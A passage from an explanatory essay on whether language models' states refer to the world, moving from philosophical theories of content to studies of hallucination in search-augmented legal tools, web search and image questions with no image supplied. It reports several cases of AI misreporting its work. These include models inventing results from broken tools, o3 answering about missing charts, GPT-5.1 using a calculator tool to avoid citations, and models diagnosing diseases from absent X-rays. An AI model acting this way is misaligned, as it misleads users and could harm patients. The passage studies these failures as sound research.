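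According to theories of phenomenal intentionality, all original content comes from conscious experience. To see a red square is to have the world seem a certain way, and other states get their content from their connection with such experiences. On this view, Swampman could think, because he would presumably be conscious. Unconscious states seem harder for the theory to explain. You still know that Paris is in France during dreamless sleep, and Lyre cites experiments which suggest that people can process the meanings of words unconsciously. Supporters can reply that such states count because they could give rise to conscious thoughts. If the theory is right, whether a language model's states have content depends on whether the model has experiences, and no one has a reliable test for that.

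### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (journal version, February 2026) apply the selection approach to language models. Their "vector grounding problem" updates Harnad's puzzle about the Chinese dictionary. The problem is whether any of a model's vectors are about the world, regardless of how people read the output.

The five kinds of grounding that they distinguish connect different things:

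| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the feeling of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding | Asking "Do you mean the Paris in Texas?" |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | A medical program looking up its rules |

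Only referential grounding connects a representation directly with the world. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, though he thinks the problem remains unsolved. The other four kinds link representations with one another, take meaning for granted or postpone the question. For instance, looking up a rule about bacteria helps only if the rule already refers to bacteria.

Sensorimotor grounding is not enough, although Harnad's own solution relied on it. To show why, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine recordings of everything people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime. A model trained to predict the next moment of these recordings would connect "football" with the sight of a ball and the movement of a leg. But like a text model, it would still be learning from a record of other people's contact with the world, though a much richer one.

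On one account, a state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something in the world and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

A text model can meet the informational condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a model as another link in this chain of learning. The patterns it learns are not arbitrary, because people wrote its training text in response to the world.

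The selection condition is harder to meet because next-token prediction is judged only against text. If a training document gives the wrong birthday for Kalai, the correct prediction repeats the error. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training, in which raters reward factual accuracy. This training preserves states that help the model give true answers, and it does so because of how those states relate to the facts, so a false answer fails by a standard outside the text.

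On this account, hallucination is not evidence that a model lacks grounding, because a state can misrepresent only if there is something it is supposed to represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that occasionally hallucinates can still have grounded states.

They argue more tentatively that a base model may meet the selection condition too. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation can take fewer parameters than memorising the descriptions. Othello-GPT, for example, predicts moves by tracking the board. They expect this mostly in limited domains like games, where the text closely follows what it describes.

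Connecting a language model to a body or a camera does not by itself add to its grounding. In a robot called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate system moves the arm, but the language model learns nothing from the results, so its grounding stays the same. A post on the Brains Blog contrasts SayCan with newer robot models whose training depends on whether their actions succeed.

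### Does training select for truth?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* (2026) objects to the selection step. It argues that a base model's features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, not the world. This seems a serious problem, because a rater who had read the fake reports about bixonimania might reward a model for describing the disease, and training would then favour a false belief.

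Some kinds of training avoid the objection. When a program checks whether code runs, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Raters who look things up are also partly responding to the facts, even if they sometimes get them wrong. But neither reply applies to every name. If no rater ever asked about Kalai, it isn't obvious that accuracy training gave the model's states a function concerning him. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where training emphasised accuracy, which may exclude many of the obscure people and papers that models get wrong.

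Havlík asks what referential grounding achieves if it doesn't show that a model understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière never intended it to show understanding. They say that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes their conclusion more modest than it may sound. In a comment on their blog post, Wojciech Kryszak makes a similar point about the simple controllers that engineers tune to keep a machine steady. People select the states of these devices for guiding successful behaviour too, so if that is enough for content, even these simple devices have it.

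### Indirect causes and referential profiles

Lyre treats grounding as a matter of degree. He argues that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding, which correspond roughly to theories based on a state's role, on shared use and on causes. He draws the bolder conclusion that these models already understand language in an elementary sense. His main evidence is that they build internal models of the world.

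He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that models are "semantic zombies", which behave as though their states had content when those states have none. We usually attribute content in order to explain behaviour, so a sceptic needs another explanation of why models do so well. On hallucination, he replies that the training text is full of contradictions and that people make things up too.

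An indirect causal link to the world is weak evidence of understanding by itself, because a printed encyclopaedia has one too. Most of the case for understanding must therefore rest on what the model does internally. Grading the whole model's understanding also doesn't identify what any one internal state represents, so we can't use the grade to determine when that state is wrong.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to treating reference as a link from one word to one thing. We can't observe such a link in other people's minds. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can answer questions about it, tell it from Paris in Texas and accept corrections. Rhee calls this pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and social uses a referential profile. People leave traces of these profiles in text, and training turns the traces into numerical relations that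 the model can use. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, without human understanding.

This fits what researchers find inside models better than a single link does, because models spread information about a name over many layers and features. But a thing can have a profile without existing. Astronomers in the 1860s could answer questions about Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist, distinguish it from Mercury and correct one another's estimates of its orbit. Rhee still includes a causal chain from the world through human practice to the model, and only that chain distinguishes Neptune from Vulcan.

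### A feature that responds to an invented name

Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on familiar names and seems to help the model recall facts. Suppose it also becomes active on the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human", and the model then generates the claim that the conference took place in Kyoto. The feature does seem to make similar errors, since it was sometimes active on the titles of songs released after the training data ended.

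Whether the feature is wrong depends on what it represents. If it represents "this thing exists" or "this name is familiar", it is wrong, because the conference doesn't exist and its name never appeared in the text that Jung and Gonen searched. If it represents "this name has familiar parts", it is right. Existence is the least likely of the three, because fictional names can be familiar too. The table gives the most natural verdict under each theory and shows whether it would also hold for a swamp twin of the model.

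| Theory | Verdict on the invented name | Same for a swamp twin? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, information only | Correct detection of familiar parts | Yes |
| Dretske, with a learning period | Misrepresentation | No, it represents nothing |
| Fodor | Misrepresentation, or nothing if steering counts | Yes |
| Millikan | Misrepresentation | No, it represents nothing |
| Conceptual role | Probably misrepresentation | Yes |
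| Interpretationism | The feature alone represents nothing | Yes |
| Phenomenal intentionality | No representation, unless the model is conscious | Yes |

On Dretske's strict definition, the feature can't carry the information that a name is familiar, because it is sometimes active for unfamiliar names. It can only indicate something that is true whenever it is active, such as the name's likeness to names in the training text. The feature could acquire the function of indicating familiar names during a learning period, and its activation on the conference's name would then be an error. But Fodor's objection applies again, because the same name would probably have activated the feature during training too.

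Fodor's theory also counts the activity as an error if invented names activate the feature only because they resemble familiar ones, which seems likely. But researchers can now do to a model what Adams and Aizawa imagined doing with an electrode. When they steer the model, they switch on a feature directly, with no familiar name in the prompt. If steering counts as a cause, the feature fails Fodor's second condition and may mean nothing.

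On Millikan's view, what a signal represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The feature triggers fact recall in later parts of the model, which improves predictions only when the model has facts to recall. The feature's function is therefore plausibly to indicate that the model has such facts, and it fails at this in the conference example. But if *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* is right about base models, the feature may represent only patterns of words, in which case it may not have misrepresented anything.

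Conceptual role theory gives the feature a similar content, something like "I know this one", because the feature promotes recall and can reduce refusals. But if the feature's role includes its response to invented names, that response no longer counts as an error. To count it as one, we need a reason to exclude it from the role.

Interpretationists would look at the whole model instead. If it consistently acted as though the conference existed, they could attribute a false belief to it. That attribution fits less well if the model gives the conference's location in one conversation and denies that the conference exists in another. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality would say that, unless the model has experiences, the feature has only the meaning researchers give it when they label it.

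Researchers' labels could also be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts, because their training is so unlike a human life. The feature might track something we have no word for, such as the kind of name that is usually followed by specific details.

An experiment could at least test whether the feature responds to familiar names or only to familiar parts of names. With a model whose training text is public, researchers could choose names whose parts are equally common but which differ in how often the whole name appears. If the feature's activity rises with the count for the whole name, "familiar name" is the better description, and its response to the invented conference looks like a mistake. If the activity depends only on the parts, the feature has probably detected what it normally detects, and the error comes later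 in the model, where familiar parts lead to an answer.

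## Do search, documents and images stop models inventing things?

Many chatbots can now search the web, and many have learned from images as well as text. Search has removed a large share of factual errors, but models that can search or take in images still describe things that are not there. If models invented things because they had no contact with the world, this access should have stopped the inventions.

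A web page is more text, so in Harnad's account a search only gives the learner more of the dictionary. The page can support a claim, but it doesn't give the words any new connection to things. A photograph comes closer to such a connection, because the thing it shows helped to produce it.

### From a question to a document

The usual way to give a model documents is retrieval-augmented generation. In a typical system:

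1. a program turns the user's question into a vector;
2. it compares this vector with those of the passages in a collection and picks the closest;
3. it adds the text of these passages to the model's context;
4. the model writes an answer, often with links to the passages.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieval to an open-book exam. A model relying on its weights may give a realistic but wrong year for an obscure court case. With retrieval, the year should be in the context, and the model only has to copy it.

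If the collection contains nothing relevant, a program that picks the closest passages will still return some. It may also pick the wrong passages when better ones exist, or the model may misread the right ones.

A poor search match can lead a model to make a false claim about a real document. Magesh and colleagues asked the research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which a judge called Brinkema wrote the opinion. The search probably chose it because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times. A lawyer who clicked on the link would have found a genuine document, which makes this error harder to notice than an invented case.

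### Legal research tools

The study tested Lexis+ AI and two other commercial tools, all of which retrieve legal documents before answering. Their makers had advertised that the tools avoided hallucinations or gave "hallucination-free" citations. Between March and May 2024, the team asked each tool 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

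The last three columns give the share of each tool's hallucinations to which a cause contributed. Some had more than one cause.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor retrieval | Inapplicable source | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

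Ask Practical Law AI searched only a limited set of articles about legal practice, which explains why it left so many questions unanswered. This did not make it much safer, since nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from retrieving the wrong sources. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea with a similar name.

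Westlaw's tool more often found a useful source but misstated its contents. In one answer, it wrote that a court had recognised players' full rights to what they made in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, so each had more chances to include an error.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents. But the team had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the study seems to have tested older versions of the tools, and LexisNexis released a new one soon after the tests. The percentages may be out of date, but the tools probably still fail in the same ways.

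### The same models with and without search

Search works best on short questions whose answers are easy to find online. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's reasoning version got 55 per cent right without the web, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). With web search it got 95 per cent, which leaves little room to improve because about 3 per cent of the test's own answers may be wrong.

That second figure comes from *HalluHard*, a test that Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed to be harder to solve with search. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and another model asked follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models being tested had to cite a source for each factual claim. A checking program then read the sources in full and counted a claim as a hallucination if its reference was wrong or did not support it.

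Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60 per cent of the time without web search and about 30 per cent with it. Part of this improvement must come from the references, which a model without search has to recall. The remaining errors often paired a real source with an invented detail. In one case, the model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although according to the paper, the answers must not change over time. The rates are approximate because the checking program agreed with human readers only 88 per cent of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

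Questions with no answer are a harder test. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Each model attempted the questions both without search and with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question. The table gives average percentages.

| Type of question | Right answers, no search | Right answers, search | Declined if unanswerable, no search | Declined if unanswerable, search |
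|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer ("Who won the 2030 World Cup?") | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Missing detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?") | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |
| All | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 |

Search made the models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to decline unanswerable ones. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, inflates the second effect, because it rejected 83 per cent of the false premises without search and only 34 per cent with it. The average for the other eight models fell from about 68 to 64 per cent. Search therefore seems not to have helped with false premises, but it doesn't seem to have done serious damage either.

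Wikipedia has plenty of text about tigers and about eggs, but its editors have little reason to write that tigers don't lay eggs, so a search about tigers' eggs may not find anything that corrects the mistake. Xie and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often when the retrieved text included negative evidence, meaning text that counts against answering the question. Legal databases contain a lot of such evidence, because courts regularly explain why a claim fails. This may be one reason the legal tools did best on questions with false premises. However, there were only 22 of these questions, and the researchers who tested the tools accepted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

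An invented name can be easier to reject, because a web search for it may find nothing at all. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often declined to describe their made-up terms and entities, probably for this reason. They did not measure the effect, and they had three reservations:

- A rare term may return a few pages, and the model may still invent things about it because it learned so little about the term in training.
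- Searches in languages other than English may find too little, so that a model declines to describe real things.
- Privacy, safety or lack of resources may rule out web search, often in fields such as health and national security where errors matter most.

The village film festival with two newspaper reports illustrates the first problem. A search might find one of the reports, which gives the date but not the founder. A model asked for the founder would then have a real document about the festival in its context, but no support for any name it gave.

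### Questions about images nobody supplied

When a user forgets to attach an image, the right response is to point out that it is missing. OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its o3 model gave answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning version. In a similar test with a broken browsing tool, the rates were 61 and 11 per cent. ("Deceptive" is OpenAI's term, and the test does not show that o3 had any intention to mislead.)

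OpenAI had trained the newer model for such situations by removing images from users' requests, switching off tools or making them return errors, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The benefit was limited on AbstentionBench, the broader test of unanswerable questions, where the model correctly declined 53 per cent, up from 44 per cent for o3.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images in 20 subject areas, but supplied no images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. When the team added instructions common in tests of image models, most of the rates rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. These rates are not directly comparable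 with those from the missing-chart study, which used different questions and settings. Still, GPT-5's poor result here suggests that the training behind its 9 per cent on missing charts did not make it check reliably for an image.

The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any, and repeated each request 200 times. The model sometimes reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it diagnosed diseases more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore still receive a cancer diagnosis.

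Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages and distinguish them from hallucinations, partly because an answer based on a mirage can be correct. But if hallucination includes unsupported statements, a mirage is a kind of hallucination. When the X-ray is missing, a correct diagnosis is either a lucky guess or a good inference from the wording of the question.

Such inferences work surprisingly often. Across six standard tests of image and video understanding, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy when the team withheld the images. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

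The habit may start in training, when a model receives an image, a question and the right answer. If the wording of the question is often enough to predict the answer, the model has little pressure to learn to use the image. GPT-5.1 also did worse on most kinds of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Rewarding only right answers might therefore even favour describing a missing image over pointing out that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis because they did not examine the models' internal activity.

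### Objects missing from the picture

Even when a model receives an image, it may describe things that aren't in it. Researchers call this object hallucination, and they were studying it in captioning programs before current chatbots existed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) mentions two early tests, CHAIR from 2018 and POPE from 2023. In POPE, the model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is in a picture.

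A good score on POPE may not show that a model relies much on the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting three-quarters of the image tokens, the vectors that carry the picture's content to the language model, lowered the accuracy of two fairly small models by only about 3 per cent. The models may have been answering partly from what usually appears in such scenes. But the remaining tokens may also have held enough information to recognise an object, since something like a car can cover many parts of a picture.

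A harder test is to show a model an object without a part that it nearly always has. If a picture shows a bicycle without a front wheel, a model that relies on what bicycles usually look like will report two wheels. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on pictures of objects that lack an essential part, and reports that current models consistently describe the part as present. In some cases, they kept giving this answer even when an external tool contradicted it. The failure may be correctable, since the paper mentions a specially trained model, NegAwareQwen, that hallucinated much less.

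The mistake about the bicycle depends on the model having learned that bicycles have two wheels. Similarly, Zucchet and colleagues found that their model became overconfident just as it began to store facts about individuals.

### Knowing what a thing is like and checking that it is there

Images may well help a model connect a word with the kind of thing it refers to, as GPT-4's more human-like ratings of visual features suggested. A model trained on thousands of labelled X-rays has a stronger basis for linking the word "fracture" to what it stands for than one trained only on text about fractures.

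A report that a patient has a fracture needs support from that patient's X-ray. Besides knowing what a fracture is, the model has to check that the X-ray is there and shows what the report describes. If a radiologist with 30 years' experience wrote a report on an empty envelope, her mistake would be failing to check for an X-ray, since she knows very well what a fracture is.

A system can check a model's answers without gathering more information about the world. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart images in which a controlling program compares a model's answers with the ones it gives when the question is rephrased or the image is removed. If removing the image makes no difference, the answer probably did not depend on it. They report that the system cut the rate of mirages to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages when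 used alone.

Someone who thinks contact with the world matters can reply that these systems have very little of it. A model cannot walk around the object in a training photograph or move closer to it. When an animal or a robot acts on a mistaken expectation, the result corrects it. For example, if it reaches for a cup that isn't there, its hand closes on nothing. Enough failures like this might teach a system to check its expectations before relying on them, which no collection of photographs would do.

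GPT-5's training with broken tools partly supports this reply, since the model had to try things that did not work. But earlier models had also used unreliable tools, and they invented the results. The difference was that OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure. Song and colleagues used a similar reward, without any tools, to teach models to decline unanswerable problems. Training a model to use tools can also teach it to misuse them. One deceptive behaviour OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 Thinking was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

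Acting in the physical world would also teach some checks more easily than others. A robot can soon find out that a cup is missing, but handling objects won't show it that the conference Methods in Intelligent Human never took place. It would have to search conference listings and treat finding nothing as evidence. People have to learn this too, even with a lifetime of physical experience, and the teenagers who claimed to know about "subjunctive scaling" apparently hadn't learned it yet.
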